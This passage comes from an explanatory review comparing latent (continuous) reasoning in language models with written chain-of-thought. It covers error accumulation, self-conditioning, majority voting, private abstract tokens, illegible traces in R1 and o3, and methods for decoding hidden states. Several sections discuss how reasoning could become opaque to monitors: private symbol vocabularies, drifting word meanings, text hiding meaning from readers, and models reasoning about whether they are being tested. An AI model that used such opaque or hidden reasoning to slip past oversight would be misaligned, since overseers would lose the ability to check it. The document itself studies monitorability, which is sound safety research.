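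Zhou and colleagues added random noise to the hidden states, much as Zou and colleagues had done with GPT-2. VITAL's accuracy fell less than Coconut's, as expected if discretization corrects errors. But another experiment suggests that rounding is not the main reason the written tokens help. They trained three versions of Qwen3-1.7B that kept the most important 20 percent of tokens, a random 20 percent, or the least important 20 percent. Averaged over four sets of word problems, these scored 65.4, 64.1 and 62.1 percent, while Coconut scored 62.0 percent.

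All three versions regularly replace a hidden state with the exact vector of a token, but the benefit seems to depend on what the token records. The version with the least important tokens did not clearly beat Coconut, as it should have if the reset helped by itself. Writing "the" gives the next step a perfectly clean input but preserves nothing from the calculation.

VITAL writes a much larger share of numbers than an ordinary written solution contains, and fewer function words and punctuation marks. This would make sense if arithmetic needs exact intermediate results. But importance scores guided the gate's choice of which words to keep, so the pattern doesn't show that the model discovered this need by itself.

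### Latent steps first, then text

In *Geometric Latent Reasoning Induces Shorter Generations in LLMs*, Kumar, Kaloga and colleagues (2026) put all the latent steps at the beginning. Their model starts from the vector of a token that marks the start of reasoning. At each latent step, an added layer predicts how far and in which direction to move from the current input vector to the next. After a fixed number of these steps, the model continues in ordinary text.

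Qwen3-1.7B's correct answers to MATH500 problems had a median length of about 350 steps when it used ten latent steps, and about 2,000 when it used written reasoning. When Kumar and colleagues limited both to 512 steps, the latent version solved more than 40 percent of the problems and written reasoning solved almost none. With a limit of 4,096 steps, written reasoning caught up and often did better.

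Ten or twenty latent steps gave the best balance of accuracy and length, while 80 or 100 reduced accuracy. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to drift, because each step adds an error and nothing brings the state back to a token. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to supporting the claim that long latent reasoning fails. However, every predicted step in training started from the vector of a correct token, while at test time the model had to chain up to 100 steps, each starting from the result of the last. The full-bandwidth transformer failed in a similar way until Wang and colleagues trained it on a longer run of its own feedback.

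Their measurements of drift do not clearly support the explanation either. After ten latent steps, the states were nearly perpendicular to the token vectors at comparable points in a written solution. The cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) was about 0.98 on word problems, and it was nearly the same for right and wrong answers. Moving away from the tokens was therefore compatible with correct reasoning, at least over ten steps.

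### How often does a model need a symbol?

No experiment has varied the interval between tokens while keeping everything else the same. The results for different numbers of latent steps look like the trade-off in machines that mix analog and digital parts, with an optimum in the middle. But training can move that optimum. Changing three percent of the training batches allowed a loop that had diverged within 30 passes to last for 1,000, so the limits of current models are poor evidence about the limits of continuous reasoning.

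VITAL doesn't establish the best interval either. Its accuracy generally rose as Zhou and colleagues increased the share of written tokens from 20 to 100 percent, but they chose 20 percent to keep the reasoning short.

How well a reader can follow the reasoning depends largely on which words remain. In one training problem for VITAL, 30 percent of a company's 600 employees got a promotion and 10 percent got a bonus, and the task is to find how many got neither. A written solution calculates 180, 60, 240 and then 360. If the model wrote only those four numbers, a reader could still reconstruct the method, because the problem is simple. In a longer plan, the omitted words might include the reason for choosing one option over another.

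Kumar and colleagues' model often begins its text in the middle of a solution, using quantities that a written trace would have introduced earlier. The ten tokens nearest to each latent state matched the relevant part of a written solution in at most 0.2 percent of cases. The full-bandwidth transformer produces a complete text that looks like any other chain of thought, but Wang and colleagues warn that their design makes monitoring harder because the model can leave more of the computation between written steps out of the text.

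## What happens after a wrong token is written?

Rounding cannot remove a wrong token after the model has written it, because every later step reads it like any other token. How long a model can reason in writing therefore depends on how much harm such mistakes do and how often something repairs them.

### When one error ruins everything

Suppose a model makes an independent error at 0.1 percent of its steps, and any error ruins the result. The chance that 1,000 steps all succeed is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 percent. In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun used this reasoning to argue that models that write one token at a time are doomed on long outputs. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, the number of steps a model can complete with probability $s$ is

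$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

If each step has a 99 percent chance of being correct, the chance of completing the task falls below one half after 69 steps. At 99.9 percent, that takes 693 steps. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which is hard to detect by testing single steps, allows tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

The formula assumes that every step matters equally. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, instead separate $k$ key tokens from the rest of a text with $n$ tokens:

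$$P \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

By one measurement, about 9 percent of tokens in ordinary text depend noticeably on distant context. If only 90 of 1,000 tokens could ruin the result, and each had an error rate of 0.1 percent, the chance of success would be 91 percent. But errors may fall mostly on those tokens. If all the errors do, and the model still makes one error per 1,000 tokens on average, each key token has an error rate of 1.1 percent. The chance of success is then 37 percent, the same as if errors were spread evenly and any of them could ruin the result. Lotfi and colleagues found something similar in quantized models, where compression disturbed the uncertain choices most.

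Arbuzov and colleagues also suggest that key tokens make up a smaller share of a text as it grows, so reliability might eventually stop falling. They present this as a synthesis of others' findings and have not fitted the model to data. If the share stayed at 9 percent, the chance of success would still decay exponentially, only more slowly.

Errors also aren't independent. If they came in bursts of ten, a model with the same average error rate would complete about 90 percent of its 1,000-step runs without any error. Repair could matter even more. Suppose a correct state goes wrong with probability $a$ at each step, and a wrong one gets repaired with probability $r$. The chance of being wrong after $n$ steps is

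$$P_n = \frac{a}{a+r}\left[1-(1-a-r)^n\right]$$

With $a = 0.001$ and no repair, the model has a 63 percent chance of being wrong after 1,000 steps. If it repairs a tenth of its outstanding errors at each step ($r = 0.1$), that chance levels off at 1 percent, however long the trace is. The compounding argument therefore depends on the assumption that $r$ is close to zero.

### Learning from one's own mistakes, in the wrong way

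The error rate can also rise as mistakes accumulate. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task in which every step is easy. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Almost every model got the first turn right. But without written reasoning, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested first, a 32-billion-parameter model, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

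The models' accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues scored only whether a model updated its previous total correctly, so an old mistake did not count again. To find the cause, they replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors and measured its accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the largest models were still nearly perfect. Their accuracy dropped as the share of errors rose, and increasing model size did not help.

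Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since a transcript full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong one. Discretization can't prevent this, because the wrong sums are clean tokens.

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports a similar effect in long answers, where corrupting a model's earlier statements hurt more than correcting them helped. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examined small models acting as agents after one of their tool commands had failed. Before the failure, that exact command was not any model's most likely next step, but afterwards the models repeated it word for word 19 percent of the time. Most of the effect came from the command's presence in the text, regardless of the error message's content.

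When Qwen3 models could reason before each answer, self-conditioning disappeared, and their accuracy at turn 100 was the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for correct results instead of likely continuations. But the program also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the new traces did not refer back to earlier answers. In other models, step-by-step reasoning did not remove self-conditioning, but hiding older turns reduced it. The benefit may therefore come partly from working out each answer without relying on earlier ones. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a mistake occurs earlier in the same trace, where the model keeps reading it.

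Reasoning also let models do much more in a single turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80 percent accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432. No model tested without written reasoning could add more than six. If GPT-5's errors were independent and never repaired, it would be making about one error per 10,000 steps. These models date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better.

Models seem to struggle most with keeping track of the total. They were almost perfect at looking up numbers or adding them when they didn't have to carry a result forward. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) similarly found that inserting blocks of text damaged a counter, which the model wrote down and reread at every step, far more than it damaged the processing within each step. Writing a value down keeps it exact, but the model still has to read and update it correctly.

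### Going back

Defenders of tokens argue that a discrete error is easy to locate and undo. Suppose a model writes that 17 × 6 = 112 and that adding 8 gives 120. It might then write "Wait", correct the product to 102 and the sum to 110, and continue. The wrong numbers remain in the text and the KV cache, where the model can still read them in later steps. An outside program can repair the error more cleanly by deleting everything from "112" onwards, including the cached results, and letting the model sample again. It can also try several continuations from that point and keep the best, which turns reasoning into a tree search.

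Checking a calculation partway through saves a lot of work. If each step fails 1 percent of the time, a 100-step calculation succeeds on 37 percent of attempts, so a program that checks only at the end and starts over after a failure needs about 273 steps on average. With a perfect check after every ten steps, it repeats only the faulty blocks and needs about 111. But if the check misses half of the faulty blocks, about 40 percent of the finished calculations will contain an error.

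None of this requires tokens. A program can save a hidden state exactly and return to it later, and Altabaa and colleagues trained a model to repair corrupted values in its latent state. The advantage of tokens is that a person or another model can read them and judge where to go back to. How much this helps depends on how reliably they find the mistake.

### How often do models notice?

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic mistakes such as "3 + 4 = 6" into the traces of reasoning models. The correction rate varied widely, even though all the models produce long traces. On GSM8K word problems, three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family corrected the mistake in the trace less than 6 percent of the time. Qwen3-4B did so 43 percent of the time, and 82 percent of the time on the harder MATH500 problems.

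On GSM8K, the R1 models still gave the right final answer in 55 to 78 percent of cases while the error in the trace was never visibly repaired. A reader who found the wrong token could therefore easily be wrong about the final answer. Phan and colleagues attribute the models' right answers to error detection in the hidden states.

Inserted mistakes may be easier to catch than natural ones, because a model's own mistakes are ones it found plausible. When the models' ordinary traces on GSM8K reached a wrong conclusion, the final answer was right only about 5 to 11 percent of the time. This figure excludes errors the models had already fixed while reasoning, so it isn't an overall repair rate.

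*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models also often leave errors in their own output that they would correct in a user's message. Its measure of this blind spot averaged 64.5 percent. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), adding the word "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89 percent across 14 open models. The models evidently could correct many of these errors but rarely began to on their own. However, in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), four open models solved fewer than 40 percent of problems even after being shown where the error was.

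Stronger reasoning models can be more robust. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) gave models a wrong first step, which typically lowered accuracy by 4 to 11 percent but did not affect Qwen3-235B. However, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which they are worse at correcting on their own.

The largest body of evidence comes from agents, which alternate between reasoning and actions such as running code. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs by Claude, GPT, Gemini and other models, with human labels for the first mistake:

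| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Next step wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Task solved despite a first mistake | 72% | 19% |

The jump in the error rate after a wrong step suggests self-conditioning but doesn't prove it. Some tasks are harder than others, and errors would cluster in the hard ones even if no error caused the next. The experiments in which Sinha and colleagues inserted errors are better evidence that one error causes another.

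Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76 percent of cases and still solved most tasks, because failing tests and error messages exposed it. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but had no similar feedback to confirm that a fix had worked. Across all domains, agents recovered from the first mistake in 30.5 percent of runs. External checks seem to matter more than how readable the text is.

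Reading the text afterwards doesn't reliably reveal the mistake either. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first wrong step in a failed run, and the best found it in 27 percent of software runs and 32 percent of computer-use runs. Human annotators agreed with one another fairly well, so the task is feasible. A 4-billion-parameter model they trained for the task did better than the much larger models. But about 43 percent of failed runs had no single decisive mistake because the failure built up gradually, which is a problem for the claim that discrete reasoning fails at a specific place.

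Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of systems with several cooperating agents. In 72 percent, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. Going back to the state just before the error would have been enough to recover in only 35 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. Since the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often such systems repair their errors.

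### A million steps

Sampling the same step several times can also catch errors, because the attempts can be compared. With von Neumann's majority vote of three, an error rate of 0.1 percent per attempt falls to about 3 in a million if the errors are independent.

| Method | Wrong per step | All 1,000 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.1% | 37% |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 0.0003% | 99.7% |
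| Majority of three, a tenth of errors common to all three | 0.01% | 90% |
| Majority of three, all errors in common | 0.1% | 37% |

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. They called GPT-4.1-mini separately for each move and gave it only the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position. The model had to write the next move and the resulting position. No call included the earlier history, so old mistakes could not influence the model through self-conditioning.

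For each move, the program kept sampling until one answer had three more votes than any other. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since these often came from confused reasoning. If each vote is right with probability $p$ and all wrong votes agree with one another, an answer that needs a lead of $k$ votes is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

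Suppose each vote is wrong 1 percent of the time. With a required lead of $k=3$ votes, the program would complete all the moves without error about 34 percent of the time, and with $k=4$, about 99 percent. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps $s$, so the total number of calls grows in proportion to $s \ln s$.

The system completed the puzzle without error, which shows that small errors need not ruin a long chain of written steps. But Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and divided the puzzle into small, equally easy steps. Most reasoning does not come with a complete list of such steps.

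The voting in their experiment corrected errors once per step of the puzzle, not once per token. It needed discrete answers because votes have to match exactly, and two continuous states would almost never match. But the program compared only the final move and position in each call. The model often wrote a few hundred tokens to reach them, and it could have done that reasoning in hidden states without changing how the votes worked.

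### Errors that voting cannot remove

Voting fails when attempts share the same mistake. If a model gets a particular step wrong 60 percent of the time, a majority vote of three attempts will be wrong 65 percent of the time, and a majority vote of 101 about 98 percent of the time. Even in the Tower of Hanoi run, one move needed 18 votes before the right answer was far enough ahead.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found many more such steps in Checkers Jumping, where two rows of pieces have to swap places. They also gave models the strategy and asked for one move at a time. The models got most moves right almost every time, but got a few wrong more than half the time. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved 20 percent of puzzles with 13 pieces on each side, which take 195 moves, and all of those with 14, which take 224. The number of steps in a task can matter less than whether it includes a step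 the model often gets wrong.

In their remedy, the model predicts eight moves ahead from several nearby positions and then votes on the move in question. A wrong move may lead to a contradiction later, which can prompt the model to revise it. This raised GPT-5.2's success rate with 13 pieces to 100 percent. A little context therefore helped the model correct errors, although Meyerson and colleagues had improved results by removing context. To save computation, the program looks ahead only when the first votes disagree, so it will still accept a wrong move if they all agree on it.

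*Limited Reasoning Space* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is more pessimistic. It found that accuracy on difficult mathematics first rose and then fell as the number of votes increased. The paper explains this with a model in which noise grows along written reasoning as it does in a continuous system, but that model treats a sampled token as a small random disturbance and leaves out the rounding. Hard steps offer a simpler explanation for the decline. When the most common answer to a problem is wrong, a few votes may still produce the right answer by luck, but many votes almost never will.

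### Can latent reasoning branch too?

Voting and search only help if the attempts differ. Critics of latent reasoning point out that a model that passes on its hidden state unchanged produces the same thoughts every time, whereas sampling tokens produces variety automatically. Adding noise to the hidden states is an obvious substitute, but it introduces the kind of error that discretization is supposed to correct.

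Repeated attempts with added randomness work at least partly for latent models. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* (You, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds the randomness either by putting Gaussian noise into each continuous thought or by randomly switching off parts of the network. With the second method, a latent model with 1 billion parameters found the right answer to 65 percent of GSM8K problems in at least one of 16 attempts, compared with 44.5 percent in a single attempt without randomness. For RoT with 4 billion parameters, the figure rose only from 37.5 to 39.7 percent. This fits Wei and colleagues' finding that RoT's answers barely depend on what its latent states contain.

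In *Latent-GRPO* (2026), noise clearly lowered accuracy on single attempts at the AIME24 competition problems. But with 64 noisy attempts, the model solved up to 15 of the 30 problems at least once, compared with 8 in its single noise-free attempt. Over many attempts at mathematical benchmarks, it also did better than a similarly trained model that reasoned in text. Latent reasoning can therefore support search, and reasoning in tokens is not always better for this purpose.

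The noise has to be the right kind. *GTS* (2026) trains a separate module to generate it and reports that more varied answers do not necessarily include more correct ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) criticizes plain Gaussian noise because it can push a state anywhere, including places where it no longer represents a sensible thought. A sampled token, by contrast, always comes from the vocabulary, and the model has assigned it a probability.

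Stability may also conflict with search. A latent loop with a gain below 1 removes deliberate noise along with errors, so different attempts would converge. Attractors could help. Noise would then change the outcome mainly when the state was near a boundary between two attractors, much as sampling matters most when two tokens have similar scores.

A right answer among many attempts is useful only if something can pick it out. The final answer can be chosen by vote, whether the attempts are latent or written. Judging latent attempts partway through is harder, because continuous thoughts come with no probabilities and existing judge models can't read them. You et al. had to train a separate model to score them, which they also used to guide a search through the latent steps. For written reasoning, Rahman et al. used their small verifier to choose among complete agent runs, which raised success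 on Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks, from 81.8 to 90.2 percent.

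## Are discrete traces always readable and continuous ones always opaque?

A judge model can read a written trace because it consists of familiar words, which discretization alone does not guarantee. Error correction only needs symbols that noise is unlikely to confuse with one another. If an engineer shuffled the labels in a model's vocabulary, so that the vector for "seven" printed as "cheese", the model would compute exactly what it did before. The decision margins would be the same, and choosing a token would remove the same errors, but the printed text would be nonsense.

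Anyone with the list of labels could undo this shuffle, but a model that develops its own symbols in training comes with no such list. The defender of tokens who proposed a vocabulary of 500 to 1,000 symbols would create one by gradually banning ordinary tokens during training, so the model has to express the missing concepts by combining the tokens that remain. This defender admits that the idea sounds terrible for AI safety, but considers it an interesting experiment while models are too weak to cause a catastrophe.

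### Reasoning in 64 private symbols

In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) added 64 new tokens to a model's vocabulary, none with any meaning in human language. The model produces up to 128 of these abstract tokens instead of a written chain of thought, then answers in ordinary text. Each token conveys at most 6 bits, so a full sequence conveys at most 768 bits.

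The new tokens start with random vectors, and the model has to learn a use for them:

1. The model trains on a question, a written solution, a sequence of abstract tokens and the answer. The abstract positions can read the written solution through attention, but the answer can't. Anything the answer needs from the solution therefore has to pass through the abstract positions.
2. The researchers remove the written solution, and the model learns to produce abstract tokens from the question alone.
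3. After three rounds of these two steps, reinforcement learning rewards sequences that lead to good answers.

These are the results for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond (a set of difficult science questions) and the AIME'25 competition problems. Token counts are averages and include the answer.

| Version | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 92.6% (1,671 tokens) | 51.5% (1,382) | 25.6% (9,343) |
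| Abstract tokens | 90.8% (144) | 50.5% (174) | 24.4% (3,438) |
| Abstract tokens, reinforcement learning only | 82.0% (118) | 41.9% (142) | 18.9% (2,849) |
| Trained on answers only | 85.8% (394) | 39.4% (499) | 18.9% (2,745) |

Abstract tokens show that a vocabulary can be discrete and useful but still unreadable. On MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, they came within two points of written reasoning with roughly a tenth of the tokens. Private codes look much weaker in DLR, which trailed written reasoning by 15 points or more.

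The AIME result is weaker evidence. At most 128 of the 3,438 tokens can be abstract, so the model wrote more than 95 percent of its output in ordinary text, presumably including most of its working. Ramji and colleagues also switched off the models' usual long reasoning mode for all versions. In tests by Lian and colleagues, the smaller Qwen3-4B scored 77 percent on the same competition with written traces averaging about 21,300 tokens. Nobody has shown that private symbols can replace written reasoning of that length.

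It is also unclear what the abstract tokens contain. When Ramji and colleagues shuffled the tokens, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 90.6 to 82.8 percent, below the score of the version trained only on answers. They take this as evidence that the model combines the symbols in a meaningful order. But accuracy may also have fallen because the shuffled sequence was unfamiliar to the model. The continuous system RoT needed familiar-looking states even though it did not use their content. Swapping in the sequence from another problem would be a better test.

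Even a complete dictionary of the 64 symbols might not be enough to follow the reasoning. When the model writes its answer, it can use the cached results at the abstract positions as well as the symbols, and each of those results can hold far more than a symbol's 6 bits. Ramji and colleagues suggest that researchers could still analyse the symbols for monitoring. They found that the model used a few symbols very often and most rarely, as people do with words, but this pattern does not show what any symbol means.

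### Where words get their meaning

Ordinary tokens have human meanings because models first learn to predict human text. When two of seven eggs break in a story, a model predicts the rest best if it uses "seven" the way the writer did. It keeps this usage when it starts writing its own reasoning. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct final answers, usually without regard to how the reasoning is worded. If an odd word appears in many successful traces, training can make it more common, and the model may gradually start using it in a sense no reader knows.

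Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, has turned the link to pretraining into criteria for deciding which points in a computation count as text. It uses them to measure opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation that does not pass through readable text. A point counts as "natural-language-rooted" if it meets these conditions:

- Pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable material at that point. Code and images qualify as well as prose.
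- Virtually all the possible outputs are tokens that acquired their meaning in that pretraining. Developers may add a few with a defined function, such as a marker for the end of a text.
- Developers have not changed the model so that it treats the tokens as a different kind of data.
- Training does not pass gradients back through the tokens to adjust the model's weights.

Learned codebooks and abstract tokens don't make a trace readable, because their entries have no meaning from pretraining. Token mixtures don't either. These methods feed back an average of several token vectors, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives "six" 60 percent and "seven" 40 percent, the next input lies between the two vectors. The model never received such an input in pretraining, and no piece of text corresponds to it.

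Coconut passes whole hidden states from one reasoning step to the next, and its training sends gradients back through them. These gradients can push every number in a hidden state in whichever direction improves the answer, whether or not the result corresponds to anything in human language. With ordinary tokens, the sampling step blocks gradients, so reinforcement learning has to try out texts and favour the successful ones, which keeps the search close to what the pretrained model might plausibly write.

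The condition about different kinds of data closes a loophole. A developer could train one network to turn each hidden state into a long text and another to turn the text back into that state. Every step would then pass through words, but training would have optimized those words to store numbers.

These criteria concern where a token's meaning came from, so meeting them is no evidence that a particular trace is readable. If reinforcement learning garbles a model's writing, the tokens still count as natural-language-rooted. Redwood Research accepts this because it wants a standard that developers can apply before training a model, when nobody knows how readable its traces will be. It also suspects that garbled writing will be easier to fix in models that reason through ordinary tokens, which seems plausible.

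### Gibberish from a faulty host

In October 2025, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reported garbled traces from several open models. The models tested included R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025, and R1-Zero, a version that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. GPT-4o scored how illegible each trace was. According to a comment on *The unintelligibility is ours*, a forum post about the readability of reasoning, the average score was 4.59 for R1-Zero, 4.30 for R1, 3.78 for QwQ and about 3.3 for smaller models trained on R1's output.

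A later experiment undermined the result for R1. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist reran the study's code on the same 100 GPQA-Diamond questions, with three attempts at each. The only important change was the company that hosted the model.

| | Original host | New host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Traces scoring 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
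| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

Both hosts seem to have run R1 with 8-bit numbers, so the number format probably doesn't explain the difference. Some other fault in the original host's set-up probably caused most of the gibberish. In a comment on the post, the study's author found this convincing and agreed that some of the paper's claims lacked good evidence. Nobody can compare either host with an official version, because DeepSeek no longer offers R1.

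The original host's copy of R1 still began every pass from an exact token vector. If a fault in the setup caused the gibberish, discretization did not prevent it from disrupting the reasoning.

The illegible passages don't seem to have helped R1 more than readable reasoning would have. Of the 60 most garbled traces, 42 led to wrong answers. On questions where the original host's traces were highly illegible on average, 78 percent of its answers were wrong, compared with 48 percent of the new host's. The study's author replied that garbled reasoning could still be better than no reasoning. The author had found almost no overall correlation between legibility and correctness in an earlier test with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions.

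Measuring legibility is also difficult. *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, a post from April 2026, reports further trouble reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and describes the limits of using language models as judges. The October study had drawn a similar criticism, that GPT-4o gave bad scores to some traces that were merely hard to follow. A judge can also be too lenient. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that a trace can be coherent from sentence to sentence and still skip critical reasoning that only a strong model could fill in. A strong judge might call such a trace legible even though a person or a weaker monitor could not follow it.

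### Words that change their meaning

The evidence from OpenAI's models is stronger. The company's reasoning model o3 wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", and a commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours* cites a finding that "overshadow" appeared in its traces up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text. Another commenter, who helped study these traces, attributes the repetition mostly to safety training, but says many words had drifted from their usual meanings earlier, while reinforcement learning was improving the model's capabilities.

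Such reasoning can be hard to interpret even when most of it is in English. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied models' reasoning about how they are tested and graded. The version on OpenAI's site reports that, by the end of capabilities training, this reasoning had become so elaborate in some scenarios that the researchers struggled to answer simple questions about it, such as whether the model thought it was in training.

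A later coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, wrote 0.55 percent of its reasoning tokens in non-Latin scripts, about 34 times GPT-5's share. These words often made sense in context, so a reader who knew the languages might still follow the trace. Such a trace is closer to what Andresen calls Thinkish than to gibberish.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning causes such drift by default. Sceptics point out that traces from Google, xAI, DeepSeek and several other developers are much closer to normal English than o3's, even though some of those models are more capable. They also argue that a strange private style is less efficient than English, so better training should remove it. Their opponents reply that meanings can drift without affecting the efficiency of the reasoning, and that other companies may have trained their models to write readably.

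This second point makes the comparison between companies weak evidence. DeepSeek trained R1 on readable solutions before reinforcement learning because R1-Zero's traces mixed languages and were hard to read. According to the discussion, Anthropic directly rewarded or penalized the reasoning of its Claude models until the 4.5 generation, and later models still learned from older models' traces. Their clear English therefore does not show what reinforcement learning would do to an unsupervised trace. But o3 is also weak evidence about the typical case, because the only other models in the discussion that write so strangely are later OpenAI models, which may have inherited the style from o3.

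Ordinary-looking text can also, in principle, carry a meaning that its readers do not notice. Even when a trace has no hidden meaning, readers may be unable to tell which steps mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measured a step's importance by sampling many continuations with and without it. If a model would succeed 50 percent of the time without a step and 80 percent with it, the step's importance is 0.3. The researchers then trained a model to judge importance from the text. Training greatly improved its judgments on traces with wrong answers, but they remained far from perfect on traces with right ones, so the wording seems to contain only part of this information.

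### Finding sums in continuous thoughts

Continuous states are not always opaque either. The simplest way to read one is the logit lens, which scores every token as if the model were about to write one at that point. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) applies it to GPT-2 versions of Coconut and CODI. In one problem, someone solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The subtotals, 30 and 40, and the total, 70, all appeared among the top tokens of Coconut's six thoughts, although the model never wrote the subtotals down.

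To automate this, they listed the ten highest-scoring tokens at each thought and searched those lists for a complete known solution. The search succeeded if it found the right answer and every number needed to calculate it, with each number appearing before the result that depends on it.

| Share of problems in which the search found a solution | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, using only numbers in the thoughts | 65% | 8% |
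| Right answers, also using numbers in the question | 93% | 71% |
| Wrong answers, also using numbers in the question | 36% | 24% |
| Right answers, searching for five other problems' solutions | 7% | 2% |

CODI's thoughts seldom contained numbers from the question, which the model can read directly. The search rarely found other problems' solutions, so it was not just finding random matches. This is good evidence that both models often calculate the intermediate results that a person would write down.

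But the method can only confirm a solution that the researcher already knows. It did worse on wrong answers partly because it looked for correct solutions, which a model that made a mistake may never have computed. A safety monitor would face this problem constantly, because it has to detect reasoning that nobody expected. The rate also fell as problems got longer, from 99 percent at two steps to 38 percent at five for Coconut, and from 85 to 20 percent for CODI, though there were only 13 and 20 problems with five steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe attribute some failures to the method, which can miss unusual solutions and numbers that take up several tokens.

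Both models learned from written solutions, which may be why their thoughts resemble such solutions. LOTUS, whose training directly targets written solutions, is also fairly readable. By contrast, the latent states of Kumar and colleagues' model almost never matched the relevant part of a solution. Even when researchers can decode a state, the model may barely use it, as with DLR-SFT's codes.

### What the loops of Huginn contain

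The looped model Huginn is harder to read. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave it short calculations such as 2 × 3 + 1 and told it to answer immediately. If Huginn worked step by step, the intermediate result, 6, should have risen in the token ranking first, and the answer, 7, some loops later. On average, over 67 problems that Huginn got right, both rose quickly in the first few loops, with the answer ranked above the intermediate result. Around the sixth loop the order reversed in most examples, which might mean that Huginn was rechecking the answer, but Lu and colleagues left this open.

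The tool Lu and colleagues used also affected what they could read. After the last of the four layers in each loop, the logit lens produced words such as "friendships" and "impulse". When they passed the same state through Huginn's two output layers before decoding it, they got digits related to the calculation. After the first layer, the logit lens gave numbers, while the other method mostly gave general words such as "answer". A researcher with only one of these tools could easily mistake a meaningful state for nonsense.

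These results don't show that Huginn reasons in a hidden language, because there may have been little step-by-step reasoning to find. Huginn solved only 19 percent of the calculations, and without written reasoning it never got more than 5 percent of GSM8K right, even with 256 loops.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) found that Huginn was weakly readable at every depth, with the logit lens picking the token the model went on to write at 15 to 25 percent of positions. This evenness is hard to reconcile with the sharp differences between layers that Lu and colleagues found, although the two papers used different prompts and measures. For Ouro, another looped model, the figure was only 1 to 7 percent in the middle of a loop, but 64 to 71 percent at the points where training had scored its predictions.

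The paper suggests that training explains both patterns. Huginn was trained with a varying number of loops, so the layer that chooses tokens had to work with states from many depths. If this explanation is right, developers could make latent states easier to decode by training the model to predict tokens from them. But predicting the next word is much easier than explaining how the model chose it, and the test used only eight prompts.

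### Turning a hidden state into sentences

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a more ambitious decoder at Anthropic. A copy of the model, called the verbalizer, receives a hidden state and describes it in up to about 500 tokens. Another copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to reproduce the original numbers. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is close. The researchers measure this by the fraction of variance explained:

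$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

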